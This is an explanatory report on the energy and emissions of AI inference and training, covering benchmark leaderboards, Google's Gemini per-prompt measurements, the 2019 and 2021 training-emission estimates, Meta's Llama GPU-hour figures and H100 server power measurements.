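*Where Do the Joules Go?* has the most detailed measurements of these effects. Chung and colleagues tested 46 models on seven tasks, using H100 and newer B200 GPUs. They varied the batch size and the number of GPUs, for a total of 1,858 configurations. In February 2026, the group released version 3.0 of its leaderboard, which covers the same two GPU models and adds a reasoning task (The ML.ENERGY Newsletter, *Release*, 2026).

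The type of task made the largest difference for language models. Ordinary chat with reasoning turned off used 184 J per answer on average, or 0.05 Wh. Graduate-level science questions with reasoning turned on used 4,625 J, or 1.3 Wh, which is 25 times as much. Both averages are for each model's most efficient setting on B200s, so a company that wants faster answers would use more energy.

Qwen 3 32B can work with or without reasoning, and its results show where the difference comes from.

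| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Chat, reasoning off | Science questions, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token at that batch size | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

The reasoning answers were 11 times as long, and each token used twice as much energy. Together, these account for the 23-fold difference in the last row. The energy per token was higher partly because long answers need large caches, which left room for only a quarter as many requests at once. Even with the batch size held at 128 for both tasks, each reasoning token used 1.5 times as much energy, since the GPU had more cache to read at every step. The reasoning questions were also harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of turning reasoning on.

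The AI Energy Score added a reasoning task in its December 2025 update. According to Fortune (2025), models that reasoned used 30 times more energy on average than models that lacked the capability or had it turned off. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), published a day earlier, gave a figure of 100 times for the same study. The ratio varies widely between models. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, Qwen3-0.6B used 46 times as much energy in the reasoning task as in ordinary text generation, and SmolLM3-3B used 697 times as much. If the ordinary test still stops after ten tokens, these ratios mostly compare a full chain of reasoning with only the start of an answer.

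That problem does not affect the results for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, because all three entries are from the reasoning task. The model used 1.1 Wh per prompt at its low reasoning setting, 4.1 Wh at medium and 5.5 Wh at high. The same leaderboard lists Qwen3-235B-A22B at 0.30 Wh and the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B at 11.1 Wh. Since the smaller model used far more energy, the difference must come from the length of the answers or the way the models were run.

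An image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Chung and colleagues found that the number of steps and the resolution could affect energy use more than the model's size. Energy per image varied 20-fold between models, and generating one video clip took between 26,000 J and 1.16 million J (7 to 322 Wh).

### Model design and GPU generation

Many recent language models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Qwen 3 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. On the reasoning task, the 32-billion-parameter version, which uses all its parameters for each token, needed 3.56 times as much energy per token. The unused parameters still occupy memory, so a large mixture-of-experts model may need more GPUs and lose part of this advantage.

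Chung and colleagues compared the B200 GPU with the older H100 at the same limits on waiting time, choosing the most energy-efficient setting for each. For language models, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons. The median saving was 35%, and results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The exceptions came mostly when answers had to be fast, because several H100s could then process larger batches than one or two B200s. The median saving was 15% for images and 4% for video.

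Adding GPUs can raise or lower the energy used per token. At a fixed batch size, it nearly always raised it, because the GPUs had to exchange data and each had less to do. But GPT-OSS 120B nearly filled the memory of a single H100, which limited the batch to 64 requests. Adding a second H100 allowed a batch of 2,048 and reduced the minimum energy per token by 68%.

### Controlled comparison or realistic serving

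The AI Energy Score team fixes the batch size at one so that differences in serving set-up do not obscure those between models. Anyone with an H100 can repeat the test without deciding how many users to simulate or how long those users will wait. A batch of one is also realistic for someone running a model alone on a personal computer. ML.ENERGY's results depend on both these decisions and the serving software. In the 2026 study, an 8-bit version of one large coding model used more energy than the 16-bit version at every batch size because of a limitation in vLLM at the time.

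Pronk and Zhao concede that a test with vLLM may measure vLLM as much as the model, but they argue that nobody can assess a model's efficiency accurately without considering how it is served. The Hugging Face team accepts that its own tests leave efficiency gains unused, and said in a post about the gpt-oss models that batching could make them more efficient.

Batching lowers energy use by different factors for different models, so a ranking at batch size one may not hold in production. Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, yet the 2025 study by Chung and colleagues found that it could use less energy per answer in large batches, because Mini's cache takes up three times as much memory. The ranking of number formats can also change with batch size. In the 2026 study, 8-bit versions of models used more energy than 16-bit versions in all seven comparisons at batch sizes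 of 8 to 16, by a median of 30%. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, they used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%. A company that chose a model or format from single-request tests could therefore pick the one that uses more energy on its busy servers.

Benchmarks that use realistic serving therefore seem the better basis for decisions about a commercial service, provided they publish results for many settings, as ML.ENERGY does. ML.ENERGY's steady state is still a favourable case, with a full queue and no quiet hours. The software package *AI Energy Benchmarks* offers both kinds of test. It uses PyTorch to compare models and has initial support for vLLM to test production deployments.

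Both leaderboards leave out the energy used by the rest of the server. *MLPerf Power* (2024), an industry-wide standard, covers complete machine-learning systems, from devices that draw microwatts to installations that draw megawatts. Participants connect a physical power analyser to the machine, so the reading includes the processors, fans and power-supply losses that GPU sensors miss. This requires direct access to the hardware, which cloud customers don't have. Chung and colleagues also point out that MLPerf Power covers at most a few models for each task, which makes it more useful for comparing machines than for choosing among dozens of models.

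### What a ranking leaves open about a closed service

The ML.ENERGY software can measure private models on their owners' hardware, but the University of Michigan (2026) notes that it cannot evaluate queries to proprietary models in private data centres. An analyst has to use an open model as a stand-in for those, and the benchmark results show that much of the resulting energy estimate depends on facts only the operator knows.

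Suppose a chatbot's undisclosed model were very similar to Qwen 3 32B. On a fully loaded B200, an answer would take 0.026 Wh of GPU energy without reasoning and 0.61 Wh with it. If the service sent one prompt in ten to the reasoning mode, the average would be about 0.085 Wh, more than three times the figure without reasoning. A small change in the share of prompts sent to reasoning would alter the average more than the typical step from an H100 to a B200. The servers' load could change it by another factor of three to five, and a different model size would change every number. Large operators also use techniques that a benchmark may lack. Elsworth and colleagues describe one in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, which saves many of the large model's steps.

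Developers of closed models can submit results to the AI Energy Score without revealing the models. Under the rules in the *Submission Portal*, they run the test on their own machines, upload the logs and confirm that the logs have not been altered. The December 2025 leaderboard includes none of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If it did, their scores would measure energy use when H100s process one request at a time, while the companies might serve the same models in large batches on different chips.

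## Google's measurement of Gemini in production

In August 2025, Google published measurements of the energy its AI assistant, Gemini Apps, used while serving the public, which cannot be obtained from outside benchmarks. Elsworth and colleagues at Google recorded the power of the machines that answered users' prompts and calculated that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*, called this the most transparent estimate yet from a big AI company.

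### From power supplies to prompts

Elsworth and colleagues treat one host tray and the accelerator trays connected to it as a single machine. Their calculation has five steps:

1. List every language model behind the Gemini app, including the supporting models that route prompts or classify and rank text.
2. Match each model to its jobs, which are tagged sets of computations, and match the jobs to the machines that ran them.
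3. Read the power supplies that feed the trays, and record how long each machine was assigned to a job and how much of that time it was idle.
4. Add up the energy over all machines and hours, and multiply by PUE to include cooling and power conversion.
5. Divide by the number of prompts in the same period. The period is at least a day, so prompts that straddle its beginning or end make no real difference.

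The table gives the formulas, with an invented example of one machine over one hour. The machine averages 1,000 W, of which the accelerators draw 700 W and the host 300 W. It is idle for 15 minutes, during which it draws 400 W. The PUE is 1.1. For the whole service, Google sums the result of each formula over every machine and hour.

| Energy | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | average machine power × assigned time × PUE | 1,100 Wh |
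| Overhead | average machine power × assigned time × (PUE − 1) | 100 Wh |
| Idle | idle power × idle time | 100 Wh |
| Active | total − overhead − idle | 900 Wh |
| Active accelerators | active energy × accelerator power ÷ machine power | 630 Wh |
| Active host | active energy × host power ÷ machine power | 270 Wh |

If the machine answered 4,400 prompts in that hour, each used 0.25 Wh. It was idle for a quarter of the hour, but that time accounted for only 9% of the energy because an idle machine draws less power. Google's idle share of energy was about 10%, so its machines may well have been idle for much more than 10% of the time, but Elsworth and colleagues do not publish the idle hours.

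Measuring at the power supplies is better than relying on chip sensors, as most researchers do, because the readings should include conversion losses and the power used by small components on each tray, which NVML and RAPL miss. However, Elsworth and colleagues give no error range for the readings.

Google uses an annual average PUE across the data centres that serve AI, weighted by energy, so a cold month does not make a model look more efficient. A known weakness of PUE, described by Babak Falsafi in a post for SIGARCH, a computer-architecture organisation, is that it counts server fans as computing equipment even though they do cooling work. Fans can take 5–15% of a server's power. This affects how much of Google's figure falls under overhead, but the total should be right as long as the power readings and the PUE use the same boundary between computing equipment and overhead.

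### The 0.24 Wh and 0.10 Wh figures

Google published a second, lower figure of 0.10 Wh to show what a narrower method would have produced. This figure counts only the energy used by active accelerators and covers only the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose these sites to imitate a benchmark, which usually keeps its machines fully occupied.

| Wh per median text prompt, May 2025 | All data centres | Most efficient 10% |
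|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Active host | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Facility overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Adding up the column gives 0.17 Wh, a figure Google does not report, and this total separates the two effects. Choosing the efficient sites lowers the accelerator energy from 0.14 to 0.10 Wh, a factor of 1.4. Counting only the accelerators accounts for another factor of 1.7. Together they produce the 2.4-fold gap.

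Google's own announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), attributes the 0.10 Wh to counting only active TPUs and GPUs and does not mention the selection of sites. Bahi describes it the same way. The figure for accelerators across Google's whole fleet is 0.14 Wh. Better use of the machines may not be the only reason for the selected sites' lower energy, since those sites may also have run smaller models or received shorter prompts.

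The factor of 1.72 comes from the first column, where accelerators account for 58% of the total (1 ÷ 0.58 = 1.72). Elsworth and colleagues propose it in place of the doubling that *MIT Technology Review* had applied to GPU measurements. They also cite the AI Energy Score, which suggests adding 30% for the host and assuming a PUE of 1.2. This gives a factor of 1.56 but leaves out idle machines.

Google's factor for converting accelerator energy to total energy is less accurate for servers whose other parts draw a larger share of the power. Accelerators drew about 70% of the power of Google's active machines, so the host added 43% to their energy. In the two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues measured, the GPUs drew only 55–59% of the power, so the other parts added 70–80%. A fleet of such servers with Google's idle share and PUE would need a factor of about 2.1. For some operators, doubling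 GPU energy may therefore be more accurate than using Google's more precise factor.

### What "median" means here

Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average and counted prompts along the list until it reached the halfway point. The median it reported is the average for the model that served the prompt at that point. Crownhart describes the median prompt as the one in the middle of the range of energy demand, but Google did not rank individual prompts.

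Suppose an assistant uses three models:

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.10 Wh |
| B | 30% | 0.24 Wh |
| C | 30% | 2.00 Wh |

Model B handles the median prompt, so the median is 0.24 Wh. The mean over all prompts is 0.71 Wh, almost three times as much. Total energy is the mean, not the median, multiplied by the number of prompts. If C's energy doubled to 4 Wh, the mean would rise to 1.31 Wh and the median would not change. If A took enough of B's traffic to handle 51% of prompts, the median would drop to 0.10 Wh, but the mean would fall by only 2%.

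Elsworth and colleagues chose the median to represent a typical user and to allow comparison over time. They found that a few prompts, which either had many tokens or ran on models with little traffic, used a disproportionate amount of energy, and that these outliers varied a lot from month to month. The mean would have varied with them, which is a good reason to publish the median but not to withhold the mean.

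The method obscures the energy use of long and reasoning requests. A request to a separate, heavier model counts towards the ranking, but its energy doesn't affect the result unless that model serves the median prompt. A long request to the model that serves the median prompt raises the figure, because it enters that model's average, but readers cannot tell by how much. Since a few long answers pull a model's average up, the true median prompt probably used less than 0.24 Wh. The mean across the service was probably higher than 0.24 Wh.

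Elsworth and colleagues also do not explain how they combine the energy used by the routing and ranking models with that used by the model that writes the answer. A prompt may pass through several models, but they seem to assign it to only one when they rank models by energy per prompt.

The figure covers only text, so it excludes requests for images and video. Bahi's reference values, which come from other systems, are 1.2 Wh for an image and 124 Wh for a short video clip. At those values, a clip uses as much energy as about 500 median text prompts, so video could take half of an assistant's energy even if only one request in 500 was for video. The climate writer Joshi argues in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* that Google left out images and video because they use a large share of the energy. Google's study contains no evidence for or against this claim,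 though Google could presumably measure image and video requests by the same method.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimated how far a median understates total electricity use. They modelled AI use at an Australian university with 20,000 students, including a mixture of chat, long documents, coding and reasoning. In their model, the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts people typed underestimated the total by a factor of 3.4, partly because of this skew and partly because one typed prompt can trigger several calls to a model. In a scenario for 2030 with heavier use of agents, the factor was about 15.

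These ratios depend on a mix of tasks that Garland and Heneghan chose for illustration, so they can't be used to correct Google's figure for Gemini. They do show why the common practice of multiplying a median to estimate the energy used by many queries is a mistake. Garland and Heneghan cite a *Washington Post* article that likened one median query to a second of microwaving and 100 questions to heating a burrito, but 100 real questions would include some energy-intensive ones.

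### The missing prompt counts and lengths

Google divided energy use by the number of prompts but has not published that number. Joshi points out that Google also gave no range and no total for the service. Outsiders don't know the number of prompts or how far the mean is from the median, so the following example uses invented figures for both. A billion text prompts a day at the median of 0.24 Wh each would need 240 MWh a day, or an average of 10 megawatts. If the mean were three times the median, they would need 30 megawatts.

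Google did not publish the length of prompts or answers, as The Decoder noted. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, adds that the study has no precise definition of a prompt. Without these lengths, it is hard to compare Gemini's energy use with that of the open models on public leaderboards. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is 864 J, which is 4.3 J per output token if the average answer has 200 tokens but 1.1 J if it has 800.

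Elsworth and colleagues give three reasons why their figure is lower than many published ones. They measured real machines and real traffic, the open models in benchmarks are probably less efficient than Gemini, and a large service can batch prompts better than a test can. All three are plausible, and the ML.ENERGY results support the third. But shorter answers or a smaller model would also lower the energy per prompt, and without token counts nobody outside Google can tell how much each factor contributes.

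Google's study gives no specific reason for withholding the number of prompts and the length of the answers. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a modelling study from Microsoft Research, attributes the limits of such disclosures to confidentiality. Both figures would interest Google's competitors.

### Emissions by both methods

Google adds a share of its hardware and direct emissions to those from electricity:

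Emissions per prompt = energy per prompt × carbon intensity + (Scope 1 + Scope 3 emissions) ÷ number of prompts

For May 2025, Google used only its market-based emissions factor of 94 g per kWh. The table adds the same calculation using the location-based factor of 345 g per kWh.

| g CO2e per median text prompt | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.023 | 0.083 |
| Hardware and direct emissions | 0.010 | 0.010 |
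| Total | 0.033 | 0.093 |

Google rounds the market-based total to 0.03 g. The location-based total is almost three times as high. Hardware and direct emissions make up 30% of the market-based total and 11% of the location-based one, which is more than you would expect from other sources' low estimates of embodied emissions.

PC Gamer reported that Shaolei Ren of the University of California and Alex de Vries-Gao of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, whose research Elsworth and colleagues cite, both objected to the market-based measure. Google justifies the measure by saying that it follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and credits companies for buying carbon-free energy. But Google could have published both market-based and location-based totals for its prompt, as the protocol requires in corporate accounts. The location-based total is the better guide to what the grids emitted, although it too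 is an annual average for the company and not specific to the places where Gemini ran.

The emissions estimate for the narrower 0.10 Wh figure is less reliable. Bahi found that the study gives it as 0.01 g in the text but 0.02 g in the table. The table attributes 0.016 g to electricity, which corresponds to 0.17 Wh at 94 g per kWh. All four components at the efficient sites add up to 0.17 Wh, so the table probably includes energy that the narrower method was supposed to leave out.

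### Cooling water and power-plant water

Google estimates water consumption by multiplying the computing equipment's energy use by the average amount of water its data centres consume per kilowatt-hour, which is 1.15 litres. At about 0.22 Wh per prompt, this gives roughly 0.25 millilitres (mL). Google reports 0.26 mL, or five drops, because it calculates from unrounded values. This is fresh water that evaporates during cooling.

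Google does not count the water that power plants use. Ren told The Verge that the company was "hiding the critical information", according to Windows Central, and de Vries-Gao said that readers see only the tip of the iceberg. Criticism of the omission continued in November 2026, when *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) reported that researchers believe the real figure is far higher.

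Google leaves out the water that power plants use because its general rule is to include what it controls and can change, and it does not operate the plants. Elsworth and colleagues add that on-site water consumption is the best measure of the company's effect on local supplies. But they count the carbon that power plants emit to supply Google's electricity, so leaving out the same plants' water is inconsistent. In Google's later *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that more efficient computing also reduces the water used indirectly to generate electricity, but they do not estimate by how much.

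Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, defended the study against The Verge's coverage. He worries that such articles reinforce a belief that using chatbots adds much to a person's water footprint. He seems to be right that it doesn't. Even if counting the water used by power plants raised the total tenfold, a median prompt would use 2.6 mL, about half a teaspoon. Leaving out that water matters more when adding up the water use of a whole service or region.

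Elsworth and colleagues compare their figure of five drops of water with earlier estimates of up to 50 mL per response, and say the difference is orders of magnitude. The 50 mL comes from an estimate for GPT-3, a much older model from another company, so the comparison is weak evidence of how efficiently Google uses water.

### The 33-fold fall in a year

Google applied the same method to data from May 2024 and found that the median prompt's energy had fallen by a factor of 33 in 12 months. The original study gave only the ratio. Vahdat and colleagues later published the starting value, 7.91 Wh. That is more than twice an often-cited 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh for ChatGPT.

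Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. These multiply to about 32, which leaves almost nothing for new chips or better buildings. The model improvements include:

- mixture-of-experts designs;
- arithmetic with shorter numbers, which takes less energy;
- small models, such as Gemini Flash, that Google trains with a larger model as teacher;
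- larger batches, which the smaller models make possible without longer waits.

Google's method of calculating the median makes its 2024 and 2025 figures harder to compare. If a large model served the median prompt in 2024 and a Flash model served it in 2025, the switch would count as an efficiency improvement. Users did get their answers for less energy, and Google says the answers were also better. But the 33-fold fall in the median does not show that any particular model became 33 times more efficient, or that the mean fell as far. Elsworth and colleagues do not say which models served the median prompt.

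Emissions per prompt fell by a factor of 44, from 1.43 to 0.03 g. They fell more than energy use mainly because Google's energy contracts lowered its market-based carbon intensity from 135 to 94 g per kWh. Market-based emissions from electricity alone fell 47-fold. Using location-based intensities of 366 and 345 g per kWh, they fell 35-fold, from 2.9 to 0.083 g.

Google's total electricity use rose over the same period. Its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024. The company's electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025, the largest increase in its history, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). Joshi and The Decoder argue that a falling figure for one prompt distracts from this growth, and *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) uses Google as an example of a company that reports efficiency while its total consumption increases.

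Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, also reports that operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that emissions reached a record. Both can be true because the 2% fall was in market-based operational emissions, while Google's supply-chain emissions rose by 25%.

These totals cover search, video, cloud customers and model training as well as Gemini, so they cannot be used to check the figure for a single prompt. Elsworth and colleagues accept that the total matters because of the number of users, even if each prompt uses little energy. Critics also objected that the per-prompt figure excludes training, which Google left to future work.

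### Outside checks and later figures

No outside body has verified the 0.24 Wh figure. Vahdat and Dean said so in a footnote to the announcement, and Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a web page that includes data for 2025, still describes the comparison of the two years as not independently verified. Google gives no reason for the lack of verification. It says it published the method to make the industry's measurements more consistent, and the formulas are clear enough for another operator to use. But checking Google's own result would also require its power readings, job records and prompt counts.

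Google does not appear to have updated the figure by December 2026. Vahdat and colleagues repeated the May 2025 value in April 2026, the web page gives the same comparison, and Brandt's announcement of the 2026 environmental report includes no new figure for a prompt. Google warned that the figure would change with new models and user habits. Because it changed 33-fold in one year, the May 2025 value is weak evidence of how much energy a Gemini prompt uses at the end of 2026.

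No other provider seems to have published comparable measurements. Bahi searched for estimates in October 2026 and found only two other companies with their own figures. OpenAI had stated an average for ChatGPT without explaining its method, and Mistral AI had published a life-cycle analysis of one model.

Garland and Heneghan list a median of 0.31 Wh from Microsoft Research next to Google's, but the Microsoft figure comes from the modelling study, not from measurements of Microsoft's machines. The model multiplies the energy of active servers by 1.31 to represent a whole fleet. Garland and Heneghan, who use the same factor, say it combines 8% for uneven demand over the day, 10% for spare machines and 10% for the network inside the data centre. The first two are illustrative assumptions and together add 19%, whereas idle machines added only about 10% to the energy of Google's active ones.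 The network allowance comes from the specifications of an NVIDIA reference system. Elsworth and colleagues estimated that the energy used by Google's internal data-centre network was negligible for a text prompt and left it out. If the 10% allowance were right for Google too, its median prompt would have used about 0.26 Wh.

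## Training energy calculated from GPU-hours: the 2019 estimates and Llama

Training is easier to account for than a service like Gemini because a training run has a beginning and an end, and a large run usually doesn't share its accelerators with other jobs. A developer who knows how many GPUs ran and for how long needs only three more numbers to estimate the emissions. Outsiders have to guess some of these inputs, and a well-known 2019 estimate was 88 times too high as a result.

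### The calculation

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give the standard calculation:

Energy (kWh) = GPU-hours × average power per GPU (W) × PUE ÷ 1,000

Emissions (tonnes CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh) ÷ 1,000

Patterson and colleagues include each chip's share of the host, network and fans in its average power. Many later users of the formula enter the chip's thermal design power (TDP) instead, so their results leave out the host, network and fans.

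Their estimate for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, shows where the numbers come from.

| Input or result | Value for GPT-3 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 3.55 million | Total arithmetic published by OpenAI, divided by the speed it measured |
| Average power per V100 GPU | 330 W | Measured by OpenAI |
| PUE | 1.10 | Supplied by OpenAI |
| Carbon intensity | 0.429 kg per kWh | US average |
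| Energy | 1,287 MWh | Calculated |
| Emissions | 552 tonnes | Calculated |

OpenAI had published the total number of arithmetic operations, 3.14 × 10²³, but not the GPU-hours. It told Patterson and colleagues that each GPU performed 24.6 trillion operations a second, and dividing the total by this speed gives the GPU time. The measured speed was about a fifth of the chip's peak of 125 trillion, so assuming the peak would have given about a fifth of the energy.

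Developers nearly always know their GPU-hours. They can measure power during the run, but they can rarely recover the readings later if they didn't save them. Some cloud companies publish the PUE of their data centres. Carbon intensity is the hardest to obtain, because it depends on the site and the month. Google's staff can look up a monthly value for each of their data centres, while most other people use a regional or national average. Carbon intensity can differ widely between sites. Google trained T5 in Taiwan on electricity with 0.545 kg of CO2e per kWh, and GShard-600B in North Carolina on electricity with 0.201 kg per kWh.

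Patterson and colleagues compared their results with those of two online calculators that fill in missing terms with typical values. The ML Emissions Calculator's estimates were 0.53 to 1.64 times theirs, and Green Algorithms' were 0.91 to 2.42 times theirs.

### The 2019 estimate of an architecture search

The debate about training emissions largely began with Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's 2019 paper, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They ran several language models on their own GPUs at the University of Massachusetts Amherst for up to a day each, measuring GPU power with nvidia-smi and processor and memory power with RAPL. To estimate emissions, they multiplied the average power by the training times the models' developers had reported, by a PUE of 1.58 and by the US average of 0.954 pounds (0.433 kg) of CO2e per kWh.

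Most of the estimates were small. Training the translation model Transformer (big) for 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs used an estimated 201 kWh and emitted 192 pounds of CO2e. The exception was a neural architecture search, an automated process that trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer and reported that the search took 979 million training steps.

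Strubell and colleagues had no energy data for the search, so they scaled up from Transformer (big), which took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight GPUs. At that rate, the search's 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours on the same GPUs. Assuming the machine drew 1,515 W and the PUE was 1.58, the arithmetic correctly gives 656,347 kWh of energy and 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of emissions.

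They compared this number with the lifetime emissions of an average car including its fuel, 126,000 pounds, so the search appeared to equal about five cars. Their table listed the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)". Patterson and colleagues complain that the popular press presented the result as the emissions from training a single model, and the heading probably contributed to this. Developers run this kind of search once for a type of problem and can then reuse the design it finds.

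### The recalculation with Google's data

Everyone who published the original search also co-wrote the 2021 recalculation, so they knew what the search had run. To save time, they had tested candidates on a reduced version of the task. The candidates were about the size of Transformer (base), a smaller model that needs 2.3 times less computation per step. Each step also processed an eighth as much data, so one GPU could do the work for which Strubell and colleagues had assumed eight.

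The remaining corrections concern the equipment. Strubell and colleagues modelled P100 GPUs in an average US data centre, but Google ran the search on its own TPU v2 chips in Georgia. The table applies the corrections one at a time.

| Correction | Divides the estimate by | Emissions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 estimate | | 284 t |
| Smaller model during the search | 2.3 | 122 t |
| An eighth of the data in each step | 8 | 15.2 t |
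| TPU v2 instead of P100 | 3.3 | 4.6 t |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 t |
| Georgia's grid instead of the US average | about 1.0 | 3.2 t |

Misreading the search procedure therefore accounts for a factor of 18.7, and the hardware and data centre for a factor of about 4.7, which multiply to 88. The grid made almost no difference because Georgia's electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the national average. Patterson and colleagues' paper contains two small errors that don't affect the conclusion. It gives 117,780 GPU-hours where its own formula gives 117,480, and a US carbon intensity of 0.423 kg where Strubell and colleagues' value converts to 0.433.

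Strubell and colleagues set out to estimate the search's energy use on average equipment, so only the factor of 18.7 was an error on their own terms. Outsiders can check that factor against the published description of the search, although Patterson and colleagues concede that the necessary details were scattered over several subsections. Nobody outside Google can verify the factor of 4.7, because it relies on the company's measurement of 208 W per TPU and its records of the site.

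Strubell and colleagues had reported almost the correct running time. A second row in their results puts the search at 32,623 hours on one TPU, and Google's staff later used 32,633. They left the energy in that row blank because there was no public information on how much power a TPU draws. With Google's figure of 208 W and a PUE of 1.10, the row would have shown about 7,500 kWh, compared with 656,347 kWh in the GPU row.

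Strubell and colleagues underestimated the energy used in an ordinary training run, that of Transformer (big) on eight P100 GPUs. Their 2019 figure was 201 kWh, about a third lower than the 316 kWh that Patterson and colleagues calculated for the same hardware after measuring 296 W per GPU with everything in the rack included. The 2019 figure relied on component sensors, which miss fans and power supplies, and apparently on readings from a different GPU, the Titan X. Strubell and colleagues made a larger error when they greatly overestimated the energy for an unusual training run, because of the amount of work they assumed it required.

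### Meta's figures for Llama

Meta is one of the few large companies to have published GPU-hours for its models, which it does in model cards, the documents that describe a model to potential users. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces the table for the whole Llama 3.1 family, which Meta trained on H100 GPUs rated at 700 W. Meta does not give energy, so the energy column below shows its GPU-hours multiplied by 700 W.

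| Model | GPU-hours | Energy at 700 W per GPU | Location-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 1.0 GWh | 420 t |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 4.9 GWh | 2,040 t |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 21.6 GWh | 8,930 t |
| Total | 39.3 million | 27.5 GWh | 11,390 t |

Meta puts the market-based emissions at zero because it matches all its electricity use with purchases of renewable energy.

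The 27.5 GWh covers the GPUs alone, at their maximum rated power. The 700 W used for each GPU is exactly the H100's rating, so it can't include any overhead for the building, although Meta describes it as peak power "adjusted for power usage efficiency", a phrase that also appears in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B*. Meta may have added overhead when it calculated the emissions. Dividing 11,390 tonnes by 27.5 GWh gives 414 g of CO2e per kWh, which could equally be the grid's carbon intensity or an intensity of 376 g multiplied by a PUE of 1.1. Meta states neither the PUE nor the carbon intensity.

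In August 2024, mrchrisadams reported in a Hugging Face post, *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, that the Llama 3.1 model card's link to its method led to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), a paper about Google's models and data centres. The post also quotes Meta's much clearer account of its method for the earlier Llama 2. Meta used the GPUs' rated power as an estimate and left out the network, the rest of the server and the cooling. Llama 2 took 3.3 million GPU-hours, about a twelfth as many as Llama 3.1.

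Even an incomplete disclosure like this one is far better than none. *Transparent Screening*, which estimates energy without using GPU-hours, gives 0.16 GWh for training Llama 3.1 70B. Meta's GPU-hours imply 4.9 GWh, about 30 times as much. *Transparent Screening* scales its estimate from other models by number of parameters and amount of training text. If no better figure for the amount of text is public, it assumes 20 tokens per parameter, which probably explains much of the gap. Meta trained the later Llama 4 Scout on roughly 370 tokens per parameter, or about 40 trillion in total.

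Training energy alone is a poor measure of the energy used per answer. If Llama 3.1 405B produced ten billion answers over its lifetime, its 21.6 GWh of training energy would add 2.2 Wh to each, several times the energy of a typical short chat. Over a trillion answers, it would add 0.02 Wh to each. Anyone can download the model and run it privately, so nobody, including Meta, can count the answers it produces.

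### Rated and measured power in H100 servers

Whether 700 W is a good value for an H100 depends on what the estimate should include. For *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) collected power measurements from servers with eight H100s each. Some came from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the rest from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that had submitted training runs on up to 64 servers to the MLPerf benchmark.

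The manufacturer rates the whole server at 10.2 kW, and the eight GPUs have a combined rating of 5.6 kW. Analysts commonly use these two numbers. The highest average power measured during any training job was between them, at 7.79 kW, or 76% of the server's rating. The table compares both ratings with the measured averages for five of the nine jobs.

| Training job | Measured average per server | Error using 5.6 kW (GPU ratings) | Error using 10.2 kW (server rating) |
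|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, one server | 7.79 kW | −28% | +31% |
| GPT-3 175B, 64 servers | 7.67 kW | −27% | +33% |
| Llama 70B fine-tuning, one server | 6.78 kW | −17% | +50% |
| ResNet image classifier, large batch | 5.76 kW | −3% | +77% |
| ResNet image classifier, small batch | 4.60 kW | +22% | +122% |

Energy estimates based on GPU power ratings are too low for most jobs because they leave out the CPUs, memory, network cards and fans. Assuming that every GPU runs at full power makes up for some of this, but during language-model training the omitted parts use more energy than that assumption adds.

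The server rating is too high because it allows for every component drawing its maximum power at once. That did not happen even in the Brookhaven team's stress test, when the server drew 8.4 kW with its GPUs and processors at full utilisation. GPUs also pause regularly during language-model training to wait for results from other GPUs, save the model or load new data, which lowers the average further. In the small-batch ResNet job, memory transfers held the GPUs to 36% utilisation, and the GPU ratings alone exceeded the power drawn by the entire server.

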